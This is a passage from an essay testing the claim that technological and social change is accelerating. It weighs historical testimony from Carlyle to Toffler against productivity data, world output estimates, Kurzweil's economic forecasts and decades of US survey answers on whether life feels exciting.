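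National averages also hide differences between industries and regions. Crafts points out that the dramatic technical progress affected only a small part of the economy, and that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. According to Hardy, the story of a sudden industrial revolution fits the area around Manchester but not Birmingham, where industry was older. Someone in Manchester could have lived through a sharp acceleration that barely shows up in the national figures. The people who singled out cotton and steam identified the right technologies decades before those technologies had much effect on the national averages.

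In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle, the best-known witness of the period, named his era "the Age of Machinery". He described machines replacing hand weavers, steamships crossing oceans, and even chickens being hatched by steam. But the essay is mainly a complaint that people had become mechanical "in head and in heart", and now ran their schools, churches and sciences by committee and apparatus. Carlyle had noticed new things and disliked what they did to people, which doesn't require a view about growth rates.

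Carlyle also knew how common such pronouncements were. He begins by mocking prophets and remarks that people had been announcing the country's ruin for fifty years. He grants that the present is an important time, "as all present time necessarily is", but still describes the character of his own age.

### A name that came late

Engels took the phrase "industrial revolution" from writers on the Continent, but his book was in German and did not appear in English until 1887. John Stuart Mill used the phrase in 1848, but the economist Arnold Toynbee is usually credited with establishing it in *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England*, published posthumously in 1884, more than a century after Arkwright's first mills were built.

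Some people noticed the changes during this century-long delay. In 1789 Combe was already writing of a revolution in manufactures. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey described a "moral revolution" over the previous forty years and named improved machinery as a chief cause. People only later agreed that all these changes belonged together and were permanent. Corfield compares this to infectious diseases, which existed long before anyone identified and named them.

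Hardy explains why even well-informed people took so long to be sure. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and many people feared that its industrial success was an artificial product of the war. The slump that followed peace seemed to confirm this. Liverpool and Huskisson could look back over several decades and treat the change as lasting only after the recovery of the early 1820s. This recognition lag, the time between a change in a trend and the point at which observers can be confident of it, lasted some forty years even for people who had the trade figures.

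Historians later made the opposite mistake, for decades describing a sharper acceleration than people had lived through. In the early 1980s, the leading estimates still had output per worker growing by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, whereas Crafts (2021) puts growth in output per hour at 0.29 percent. His paper, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews recent research that points to a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

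### From Henry Adams to Middletown

Americans in the early twentieth century had better reason to say that things were speeding up. Crafts cites estimates that total factor productivity in the United States grew by 0.4 percent a year from 1855 to 1890, 1.3 percent from 1890 to 1905 and 1.5 percent from 1905 to 1927. The rate more than tripled within an adult's memory. People could also see the technologies behind it. *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the country had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926. Electric utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926, doubling their output about every five years.

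The historian Henry Adams saw a huge electric dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900 and described having his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". In his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*, he tried to turn this feeling into a "law of acceleration". He treated progress as growth in the energy people command and used coal to measure it. He wrote that the useful power the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He thought that if this continued, the human mind would have to make a jump to keep up.

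Adams's ten-year doubling time is roughly right for useful power, if his estimate of the gain in efficiency was right. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil's historical estimates put world coal use in 1900 at about sixteen times its level in 1840, which is four doublings in sixty years, or one every fifteen years. But Adams also believed that a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. A fourfold gain would mean that useful power grew 64-fold, which is six doublings, or one per decade.

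Adams's coal figures support steady exponential growth, though, not an acceleration. He confused the two about a century before Kurzweil, as a reader of the headline version of Kurzweil's law easily could, and with the same ten-year doubling. American productivity really was accelerating at the time, but his coal figures did not show it.

The Chicago architect Daniel Burnham made a similar claim at a town planning conference in London in 1910. He said that a "mighty change" had come about in fifty years and that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated", so the next two generations would demand and get results that would stagger his own. He was right about the United States, but on Crafts's figures, growth in British output per hour fell from 1.18 percent a year between 1873 and 1899 to 0.84 percent between 1899 and 1913. It would be interesting to know whether any of his British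 listeners objected, since they too had seen electric light and motor cars arrive.

For *Middletown* (1929), the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd spent more than a year in Muncie, Indiana, in the mid-1920s, and used records and interviews to compare life there with life in about 1890. One resident told them they didn't need to study what was changing the country, because he could tell them in four letters: A-U-T-O. The Lynds concluded that Americans were probably living through one of the fastest periods of change in the history of human institutions.

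Of these witnesses, the Lynds came closest to measuring change, because their baseline did not depend on their own memory. They found that change was fast in work and leisure, where the new machines were, and slow in religion. But comparing 1890 with the 1920s gives only one rate of change for Muncie. To show that change had accelerated, they would have needed a matching study of 1855 to 1890.

### Toffler's timing

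The American writer Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" in the 1960s for the disorientation people feel when the future arrives too early. His book *Future Shock* (1970) became a best-seller. Toffler thought "second industrial revolution" was too weak a name for the change under way, which he considered probably the second great break in human history, comparable only with the shift from barbarism to civilisation. He expected change to continue "with increasing velocity" and to crush many people.

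Productivity growth slowed within about three years. In Britain, output per hour grew by 3.74 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 but by only 2.18 percent a year between 1973 and 1995, according to Crafts. Kavanagh and colleagues report the economist Robert Gordon's finding that US productivity growth peaked between 1928 and 1950 and was slow after 1972.

The speed Toffler described was real. He was writing at the end of Britain's fastest quarter-century of economic growth, and American growth was also still high, though past Gordon's peak. He was wrong to assume that the speed would keep increasing. Even well-read observers of the same decade could disagree completely about whether its technology was changing fast. Drucker, writing only a year before Toffler, thought that industrial technology was still largely Victorian.

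### What the repetition proves

ITIF compares Toffler's passage with a similar one from 2014, in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee say that doublings now come much faster than in the first machine age. With Adams as a third example, the article argues that people have long believed that change had just become unprecedented, partly because nobody gets attention by saying that the pace is normal, and partly because people overestimate change in the few things they watch closely. ITIF thinks people who believe this today are mistaken too.

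Adams is an awkward example of a false alarm. The same article argues that the years between the late 1890s and the early 1920s transformed America, and offers them as proof that change today is nothing special. If so, Adams was right to be startled, which makes the article's list of past alarms less reassuring.

The repetition does show that such reports are weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prominent writers call the pace of change unprecedented in 90 percent of decades when growth is accelerating and in 80 percent of decades when it isn't. Someone who gives an acceleration a 50 percent chance, and then hears writers say this, should raise that estimate to only 53 percent. If writers said it in only 30 percent of decades without an acceleration, the estimate should rise to 75 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on how often people say it when it is false. But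 evidence this weak can't count for much against an acceleration either, and the claim could be true now even though people also made it in 1970.

The witnesses may each have been right about their own time. If change has been accelerating for centuries, every generation lives through the fastest change so far, and we would expect it to say so. Kurzweil's theory predicts this pattern, which fits Adams, Burnham and the Lynds well and Toffler fairly well.

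This claim fits the other cases badly. The writer of 1767 was astonished at a time of no measurable productivity growth. Growth slowed after 1973, but books about acceleration continued to appear. Kavanagh and colleagues list *Thriving on Chaos* (1989), *Faster* (1999) and *The Great Acceleration* (2017), among others. The last, by the British journalist Robert Colvile, appeared after British output per hour had grown by only 0.07 percent a year between 2007 and 2016, the worst performance since the eighteenth century. Defenders can answer that productivity is a poor measure of technology, and that canals in 1767 and smartphones in 2017 were spreading fast despite weak productivity growth. That may be true, but then the claim is about particular technologies, and some technology is nearly always spreading fast.

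Not everyone says that change is speeding up. These exceptions matter because people's reports of acceleration are evidence only if they depend on what is actually happening. The German economist Gerhard Mensch described a "stalemate in technology" in the 1970s, and was roughly right about the timing. By the 2010s, several economists were writing about long-term stagnation. But these writers mostly worked from data, and their books did not shape the popular mood the way Toffler's did.

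### Do people adapt faster too?

Toffler feared that change would outrun people's ability to cope with it. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, agrees that change is accelerating but argues that people's ability to adapt has improved even faster. From the 1830s, making matches with white phosphorus rotted factory workers' jaws, and most countries did not ban these matches until 1912 or so, about eighty years later. Radium paint, introduced around 1914, also damaged jaws, but it had gone out of use by 1960 or 1970. The world also coped better with a pandemic in 2020 than in 1918. Crawford attributes the improvement to scientists detecting problems sooner and to modern communications, transport and factories, which make a faster response possible.

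Crawford admits that he thought of these examples off the top of his head and may have picked ones that suit his argument. A yoga teacher who read it made the better objection that Toffler was worried about psychological breakdown, and banning a poisonous paint more quickly doesn't show whether people feel overwhelmed. Her own students, mostly educated and well off, were not doing well, so institutions may adapt faster than people can adjust psychologically.

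If Crawford is even partly right, adaptation is a problem for these witnesses' accounts as well as for Kurzweil. If the pace of change and people's capacity to deal with it both double, people will not record the acceleration in their diaries. Similar complaints in 1829, 1910 and 1970 are therefore compatible with either a constant pace or a rising pace that people kept up with.

### Whose testimony survives

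Almost all of these witnesses wrote for a living, governed, or belonged to prominent families. Adams was the grandson and great-grandson of presidents, and Carlyle published in the *Edinburgh Review*. Such people read about inventions, went to exhibitions and were expected to have opinions about the age. The weavers Carlyle described being replaced by machines experienced technical change much more directly. Some of them could presumably have said in which year it reached their village, but few left essays about it. Farm labourers, who might have reported that little had changed, left even fewer.

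This bias could work in either direction. Essayists may exaggerate change because they are paid to find it, or miss changes in workshops they never enter. The Lynds asked ordinary residents, which is another reason to give their study more weight, but Kavanagh and colleagues mention that it covered only the city's white population.

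## Do measured rates show the acceleration that people report?

Most witnesses to earlier accelerations described a single period of change and had no other to compare it with. Critics who cite their grandparents' lives do make a comparison. In *Singular Simplicity*, the German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) argued that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her life. For his own lifetime, Nordmann, born in 1956, could name the information age, the contraceptive pill and a moon landing that led to little.

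The comparison is a bit unfair, since she had about eighty years and he had about fifty-two. Phil (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compared periods of equal length and concluded that daily life had changed far more between 1910 and 1960 than between 1964 and 2014. He had started Elmore Leonard's 1969 crime novel *The Big Bounce* and guessed that it dated from the 1990s or so, until he reached a "hundred thousand dollar house" that was clearly meant to sound expensive. The characters work nine to five, fly on holiday and drive to shopping centres, much as people did in 2014. In 1910, by contrast, there were 8 telephones for every 100 Americans, 30 percent of workers farmed, and most people used outhouses and had never ridden in a car. By 1960 most had plumbing, a telephone, a television and a refrigerator.

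An old novel is a weak test of how much technology has changed, because a reader in 2014 still knows what everything in it is. A reader in 1969 would have to work out why the characters in a 2014 novel keep looking at their telephones, and how one of them found a stranger's address within seconds. Phil was also only a fifth of the way through the book, and he conceded that the absence of mobile phones might become glaring later.

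Others reply that people forget small improvements. One of Nordmann's readers agreed with him at first, but changed sides after listing more than a hundred things that had changed since about 1957, from cash machines to nearly painless dentistry. This reader argued that our grandparents got a few big changes, while we got so many improvements that we lose track of them. But the list has separate entries for CD-ROMs, DVD-ROMs and Blu-ray discs, which together may not matter more than the flush toilet. The timeline printed with Nordmann's article had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and another reader pointed out that the result depends on which inventions one selects and how large one draws them.

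Even official infant mortality figures can support either side. One of Phil's readers cited figures showing that about 10 percent of American babies died before their first birthday in 1915, about 3 percent in 1960 and about half a percent by 2014. The first fall meant that 7 more babies in every 100 survived, and the second only 2.5 more. But the death rate fell by 70 percent in the first 45 years and by more than 80 percent in the next 54, so in percentage terms progress was about equally fast. Parents would surely have noticed the first fall more. Phil admitted that he could not think of a way to quantify his claim, and this example suggests that the difficulty is in choosing whether to count lives or percentages.

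### Counting inventions and gadgets

In 2005, Huebner analysed 7,198 innovations and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 and was now falling rapidly. Kavanagh and colleagues, who summarise the dispute, name three critics who replied within the year, including Modis, who also counts milestones. The critics argued that innovation is practically impossible to measure objectively, and that Huebner had distorted the results by adjusting for population.

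Adjusting for population matters a great deal because world population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the number of innovations each year could have tripled while the number per person fell. Innovations per person may be a reasonable measure of how inventive people are. But everyone can use the same invention, so a person's experience of change depends on the total. Huebner's peak is therefore weak evidence about whether people should feel that things are speeding up, even if his list is perfect.

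Another measure is how fast people take up new products. ITIF reports that radio went from 10 percent of American households in 1925 to 68 percent in 1935, and that television was in half of American homes eight years after it went on sale. The radio figures make the popular claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners doubtful. The United States had about 127 million people in 1935, so well over 50 million of them lived in a home with a radio only fifteen years after regular broadcasting began. Whoever calculated the 38 years presumably counted from the invention of wireless telegraphy in the 1890s, when households had nothing to listen to.

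American factories made 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 and 3.6 million in 1923, so production doubled about every two years and four months. That is only slightly slower than Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. Someone who judged the whole economy by its newest industry would have seen very fast growth in 1910 as well as in 2010.

ITIF then weakens its case by choosing recent products that flopped. It says that home robots, Fitbits, 3D printers and virtual-reality goggles are in far fewer than half of homes, but the 1920s also had unsuccessful gadgets, which nobody remembers now. It argues more convincingly that people today buy new things sooner partly because they are richer. It also cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the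 early 1970s. This counts against Kurzweil's claim that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. Progress in chips stayed fast because companies kept adding researchers.

### Social change since 1900

Stories about grandparents mix technology with everything else in their lives. Kavanagh and colleagues deliberately left technology out and asked whether American society had been changing unusually fast. They used only American data because the country had led the world economy and kept good records. Their data start around 1900 where possible, and they most often compared the periods before and after 1970. Their indicators fall into seven categories: population; health; home, education and leisure; religion; work; wealth; and law and order.

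For indicators of change that ordinary people would feel, they used a stress scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. It scores events in "life change units" by how much stress each is likely to cause. The death of a spouse scores highest, followed by divorce, separation, imprisonment, the death of a close relative, injury or illness, marriage and dismissal from work. If such events are common, people should feel that a lot is changing.

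Most of the indicators had become steadier. Maternal deaths fell from 582 per 100,000 births in 1935 to 40 in 1956, and then more slowly to 7.1 in 1998. Population growth varied from year to year more than three times as much in the first half of the century as in the second, and the suicide rate varied 2.3 times as much. The mix of occupations has recently changed less than half as fast as in the 1900s and the 1940s. Americans have moved around the country less since about 1980, and the share who call themselves happy has hardly changed in fifty years.

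There were exceptions. Acceptance of sex between adults of the same sex rose from 22 percent around 1993 to 44 percent in 2012. The share of income going to the richest 1 percent has risen since 1980, and the white share of the population has fallen from 90 percent in 1950 to just over 70 percent. In Muncie, the Lynds' Middletown, 94 percent of high-school students in 1924 agreed that Christianity was the one true religion and that everyone should convert to it. By 1977 only 41 percent did, but that share had barely changed by 1999.

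Kavanagh and his colleagues tentatively conclude that American society changed less between 1970 and 2020 than between 1920 and 1970. They also found no sign of the fifty-year waves that the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff proposed in 1925. Their data better fit a pattern of long quiet spells and short bursts of upheaval.

They seriously doubt whether anyone can measure this. Because the indicators can't be added together, the conclusion rests on looking at 22 charts. A crime rate depends on how hard the authorities look for crime, and people may understand a survey question differently after fifty years. They also left out working hours and illegal drug use, among other things. They suspect that the feeling of living through rapid change may come as much from psychology as from circumstances.

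The stress scale creates a further problem because it makes mortality support the conclusion twice. The high death rates of the early twentieth century count as turbulence, since so many people were bereaved, and the fall in death rates counts as rapid change. Several of the comparisons also split the century at 1950, which puts both world wars and the Depression in the earlier half, so they are weaker evidence about what happened after 1970. Still, few of the indicators point the other way. If American society really has become calmer, people who have felt an acceleration since 1970 were probably not responding to faster social change. The remaining explanations are that they were responding to technology or to their own crowded days, or that they were mistaken.

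### World output over two thousand years

Economic output is easier to measure than social change. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The growth rates in the last column follow from the rule of 70.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Approximate growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
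| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.1% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.8% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| After 1995 | more than 20 | less than 3.5% |

Until 1975, this is an acceleration in the strict sense. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses the same estimates, finds that each time the world economy doubled, its yearly gain grew by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4. This corresponds to an exponent r of 1.5 to 1.75 in Ord's equation, where steady exponential growth has an r of 1. A curve fitted to the years from 1300 to 1950 reaches infinity in the late twentieth century, but growth slowed instead.

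The table supports Nordmann's family history. His grandmother was born when world output took about 40 years to double and died when it took about 15. Nordmann was nineteen when the fastest doubling ended, and growth was slower for the rest of the period. But these figures are for total output, so part of the mid-century peak came from rapid population growth rather than better technology.

It is unclear whether the slowdown is permanent. *Hyperbolic growth* tentatively predicts that the acceleration will resume because it has lasted so long. It sketches doublings that take 10 years, then 5, then 2, but leaves open whether they will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader replied that world output had doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth had fallen from about 6 percent to about 3.5. Before then, apart from short fluctuations, growth had always been faster after three doublings.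 The reader thought this suggested that the fastest growth is already behind us. Both are reasonable readings of the same curve, though the last fifty years, which are most of what anyone alive today can remember, are a small part of it.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled the same history as three modes of steady exponential growth rather than as continuous acceleration. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Growth speeds up only when one mode takes over from another. Farming replaced hunting fairly sharply because the two competed for land and labour, but the change from farming to industry has been slow because they helped each other.

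On this account, most people in history lived in a period with no acceleration to notice. Hanson also suggests that a new growth mode may exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Someone tracking journals in the eighteenth century might have seen signs of industrial growth earlier than someone tracking economic output.

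Hanson put the doubling time of output in the late 1990s at about 15 years, or 4.7 percent growth a year. Hanson's model has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, when growth would be the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5 percent. Growth should therefore have risen, but by the reader's figure it was about 3.5 percent in the late 2010s. The model also implies that if there is a fourth growth mode, and it is as much faster than industry as earlier modes were than their predecessors, output will double every one to three weeks, which anyone would notice.

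### How far to trust the old figures

DeLong's early numbers are based mostly on population estimates. No one recorded world output in the year 500, so he calculated output per person from population growth, assuming that people near subsistence turned extra production into extra children. If a better plough led people to eat better rather than have more children, the improvement would not appear in the estimates.

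The oldest figures are even less reliable. Hanson rejected DeLong's numbers for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 source, and replaced them with two population estimates drawn largely from genetics: about ten thousand people two million years ago and, more than a million years later, about half a million. His modes fit the 54 points in his whole series with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single smooth curve that reaches infinity, but his model has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better. AI Impacts finds DeLong's estimates plausible but hasn't checked them in depth, and says that its conclusions don't depend on the earliest ones.

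How this dispute is resolved affects whether we conclude that growth rose smoothly or in jumps, and therefore what we expect next. It matters less for what people could notice, because early growth changed too slowly to see in either case, and the evidence for the slowdown since the 1970s does not depend on guesses about prehistory.

### American productivity since 1973

Labour productivity is a better guide to technology than total output is. The table gives average growth in American output per hour, outside farming and government, over four periods.

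| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% | 47 years |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% | 23 years |
| 2005–2019 | about 1.5% | 47 years |
| 2020–2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |

The first figure comes from *The Productivity Mystery*, a web page that charts the annual data and puts growth before 1973 at nearly 3 percent. The second follows from the other averages and the long-run average. The third is the official average for late 2007 to late 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) reports business-sector growth of only 1.1 percent from 2010 to 2019, the slowest decade since the Second World War.

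The last figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), covers late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 and equals the average since 1947. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the latest year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The annual figures behind the average are erratic: 2.1 percent in 2021, minus 1.5 in 2022, then 2.0, 3.0 and 2.2. In March 2026 the Bureau raised its estimate for the whole period from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, partly because it had revised down the hours worked in 2024 and 2025.

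American productivity growth has therefore accelerated twice since 1973, and the first acceleration faded after about a decade. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the current trend a little higher, at 2.5 percent. If that lasts, growth will be comparable to that of 1997 to 2005, but slower than in the long boom from the mid-1940s to the mid-1960s. An American who retired in 2026 has seen growth fall, rise, fall and rise again, rather than climb from one decade to the next as Kurzweil's theory requires.

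Kurzweil's timing was like Toffler's. He published his essay in 2001, when productivity was growing about twice as fast as it had a decade earlier. His book about the approaching singularity came out in 2005, just as growth fell back. He may well have noticed a real acceleration, but he took it for part of a permanent one.

It is less certain that the current upturn reflects better technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports that labour productivity has made solid gains in recent years, but total factor productivity has grown only modestly. Extra equipment may account for the difference, since companies have been investing heavily in AI and its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) compares this with the internet boom, when labour productivity also began to grow faster than total factor productivity around mid-1996.

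The comparison is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects an AI boom, because total factor productivity grew quickly in that earlier period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* gives growth of 2.0 percent a year for 1960 to 1973 and lower rates for every later period: zero for 1973 to 1981, 0.7 percent for 1981 to 1997, 1.7 percent for 1997 to 2005 and 0.4 percent for 2005 to 2018.

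### An audit of Kurzweil's economics

Kurzweil rarely turned his law into economic forecasts, but he did in the 2001 essay. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a passage in which he says that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that its underlying growth rate would keep rising double exponentially. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short.

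FAI found that from 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those years. A growth rate that was rising double exponentially should have passed 3.5 percent more than twice in 23 years, even if Kurzweil was describing what the economy could do rather than what it would do each year. He left the key paragraph out of later reprints. FAI adds that growth has been above Kurzweil's 3.5 percent threshold in most quarters since the start of 2025.

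In 2024 Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, and called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. His explanation is that the statistics leave out much of what information technology gives people. Nordmann also distrusts the statistics, but because he thinks people wrongly credit technology for the growth of output since 1750, when much of it came from new markets and a finer division of labour.

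### Why computers took so long to show up

Solow's remark about computers and productivity has at least three possible explanations: computers were not very useful yet, they were useful but statisticians could not measure the benefits, or the benefits needed more time to appear. Productivity growth doubled after 1995, eight years after he wrote, which fits the third explanation best.

New technologies, including steam, have often taken a long time to affect the economy. According to a San Francisco Fed speech (2026), nearly a hundred years passed between Michael Faraday's generation of electric current, around 1830, and electricity raising productivity growth. People excited by a dynamo in 1900 or a desktop computer in 1987 could have been right about the machine but decades early about its economic effects.

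However, an explanation that allows a hundred-year delay can account for almost any period of slow growth. It also does not explain the years after 2005 well. Computers had already raised growth by then, and smartphones spread to most of the population within a decade, but productivity growth halved. For Kurzweil to be right, there must be either a second long delay or a large error in the figures.

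### Could free goods hide the acceleration?

Kurzweil argues that economic figures understate technological progress. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought the IBM computer he used as a student, the purchase added $3.1 million to recorded economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, but buying one adds only a few hundred dollars. Many of the services on it are free, so they add to recorded activity only through advertising.

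The smartphone example is weaker than it sounds. Productivity statistics use real output, meaning spending adjusted for price changes. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, statisticians who recognise the improvement will record that the price of computing has halved and real output has doubled. They may underestimate such improvements. But a machine with 100,000 times the computing power is not worth 100,000 times as much to its owner. FAI suggests that people value each further improvement in computing less, and ITIF says a computer that is twice as fast is "still a computer that does what it did before".

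Kurzweil estimates the value of free services from the time people spend on them. He values 35 minutes a day on Facebook for 72 percent of 258 million American adults at the minimum wage, which comes to $287 billion a year. Applying the same method to all social media, at about two hours a day, gives a little over $1 trillion, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

If American productivity had really kept growing at 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, but statisticians had recorded only half of that growth, true output in 2019 would have been about 25 percent higher than the official figure. Non-farm business accounts for about three-quarters of the economy, which produced some $21 trillion that year, so the missing output would have been worth roughly $4 trillion. Kurzweil's own estimate for social media accounts for about a quarter of that. Even adding all of the missing output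 would only bring growth back to its late-1990s rate, far short of a sixfold rise in the pace of change since 2000.

Even a quarter is too high, because it counts the whole value of the time rather than the gain over what people did before. An American who watched two hours of television every evening in 1975 was also using a free service funded by advertisers. Priced at the minimum wage, those two hours were worth as much as two hours on social media, and eight hours of sleep would be worth four times as much. Free goods can explain a slowdown only if they have become more valuable than those of earlier decades, and Kurzweil's calculation doesn't include that comparison.

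Statisticians were also missing things before 2005. When penicillin saved a child from scarlet fever in 1950, for example, it added only the few dollars it cost to that year's measured output. A fair correction would have to cover the whole twentieth century, including the products on Nordmann's list. DeLong offers a version of his world figures that gives extra credit for new kinds of goods, but *Hyperbolic growth* and AI Impacts both use the version without it.

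## Has life come to feel more exciting, more routine or too fast?

People who compare their lives with their grandparents' have to rely on memory or family stories. A repeated survey avoids this by asking new samples of people the same question about their current lives over many years. One such question is whether Americans find life exciting, routine or dull. If technology keeps bringing new things into ordinary life at a rising pace, one might expect fewer people to call life routine.

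The General Social Survey, conducted since 1972 by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, includes the question "In general, do you find life exciting, routine, or dull?" *Trends in Psychological Well-being* (Smith and Son, 2013) quotes this wording and treats the answers as a measure of well-being, alongside happiness and satisfaction with work, marriage and money. The question does not mention technology and was not designed to test for acceleration.

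### Fifty years of answers

The first four rows of the table each average one decade's surveys, and the fifth averages those of 2010, 2012 and 2014. The yearly figures behind these averages come from *Trends in Psychological Well-Being, 1972-2014* (Smith, Son and Schapiro, 2015). Each of the last two rows shows a single survey.

| Surveys | Exciting | Routine | Dull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s | 44.8% | 50.5% | 4.8% |
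| 1980s | 46.3% | 49.0% | 4.7% |
| 1990s | 46.9% | 48.9% | 4.1% |
| 2000s | 49.5% | 46.5% | 4.0% |
| 2010–2014 | 52.1% | 43.4% | 4.5% |
| 2021 | 36% | 59% | about 5% |
| 2022 | 43% | 52% | 4% |

The share of Americans who called life exciting rose slowly, by about seven percentage points between the 1970s and the early 2010s. It peaked at 52.7 percent in 2012, and Smith and Son put the average for 2010 and 2012 at 52.4 percent. The share who called life dull hardly moved, so almost all of the increase came from a fall in the share who called it routine.

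This increase is too large to be an accident of sampling. Each survey asked between 870 and about 2,000 people the question. With 1,500 answers, chance alone can easily move the result by 2 or 3 points, so changes from one survey to the next are mostly noise. But this increase is more than 7 points, and the two figures being compared are each based on more than 4,000 answers.

A change in how NORC chose its respondents doesn't explain the increase either. According to the General Social Survey's *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*, interviewers had to fill quotas on each block up to 1974. From 1975 the survey had money for a full probability sample, in which chance decides who takes part. The share of respondents who called life exciting averaged 44.9 percent in 1973 and 1974, and 44.8 percent in 1976 and 1977.

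### The collapse in 2021

According to The Hill's *The new American malaise*, the share of Americans who called their lives exciting fell from 49 percent in 2018 to 36 percent in 2021, the lowest on record, while the share who called them routine reached a record high of 59 percent. The Baptist Messenger, a church newspaper, puts the exciting share at 51 percent in 2018 and 35 percent in 2021, possibly because the two weighted the answers differently. Either way, the exciting share fell about twice as far in three years as it had risen in the previous forty.

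The pandemic is the obvious cause of the fall, since people who could not travel, eat out or visit their friends had good reason to call life routine. But 2021 was also the first year the survey used online questionnaires, after decades of interviews in people's homes. People tend to describe their lives more cheerfully to an interviewer than in an online questionnaire, so some of the fall may reflect the new method rather than a change in how Americans had felt since 2018.

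Answers to other questions moved in the same direction. In NORC's figures, the share of Americans who were "very happy" fell from 31 percent in 2018 to 19 percent in 2021, while the share who were "not too happy" rose from 13 percent to 24. Before then, the lowest "very happy" share had been 28.8 percent, in 2010, after the worst recession since the 1930s. The fall was probably this steep both because the pandemic was far worse for morale than the recession and because the new survey method matters a great deal. The method can't account for everything, because Gallup, a separate polling company, also found a large fall in satisfaction with the overall quality of life, which The Hill puts at 15 points between 2020 and early 2022.

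By 2022 the share of people who found life exciting had recovered to 43 percent, roughly the same as in 1974. This recovery is as hard to interpret as the fall, because the pandemic was easing while NORC was bringing back some face-to-face interviews alongside its online questionnaires. The share was still 6 to 8 points lower than in 2018, and these percentages don't show how much of that drop is real.

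The 2024 survey should be easier to compare with 2022. NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists the question on two of the three questionnaire versions and says the survey kept the 2022 experimental design. Both surveys mixed the two methods, and most of the 2022 interviews took place before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. Comparing 2022 with 2024 would therefore come closer than any other comparison in the series to showing how Americans felt before and after chatbots arrived, although plenty of other things happened in those two years.

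### Does excitement follow productivity?

If people find life more exciting when technology improves faster, the share who call life exciting should rise and fall with productivity growth. The two moved in the same direction in only the first of three changes in growth. The share averaged 45.9 percent in the surveys from 1973 to 1994, when productivity growth was slow, and 48.9 percent in those from 1996 to 2004, when growth was about twice as fast. Growth then halved, but the share rose to an average of 51.0 percent in the surveys from 2006 to 2014. After 2019 growth picked up, but the share fell sharply.

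Individual years make even that one doubtful. In 1998 and 2000, well into the productivity boom and as the internet spread into millions of homes, 45.2 and 46.6 percent of Americans called life exciting, which was typical of the 1980s. The share then jumped to 52.3 percent in 2002, after the internet bubble had burst and a few months after the attacks of September 11. Someone relying only on these answers would date the technological boom to the wrong years.

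The share of people who find life exciting rose between 1973 and 2012, while output per hour, a measure of the level of technology, roughly doubled. However, any two things that rise over the same forty years will correlate, whether or not they are connected. Even if these two are connected, that would not show that people noticed an acceleration, because steady exponential growth also raises the level of technology.

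Kurzweil estimates that the pace of progress doubles every decade, which would mean technology was advancing about twelve times as fast in 2012 as in the mid-1970s. Over the same period, the share of Americans who found life exciting rose only from slightly under half to slightly over half. Either the pace of technology did not rise twelvefold, or it barely affects how people answer the question. The differences between groups of Americans suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

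### Who finds life exciting?

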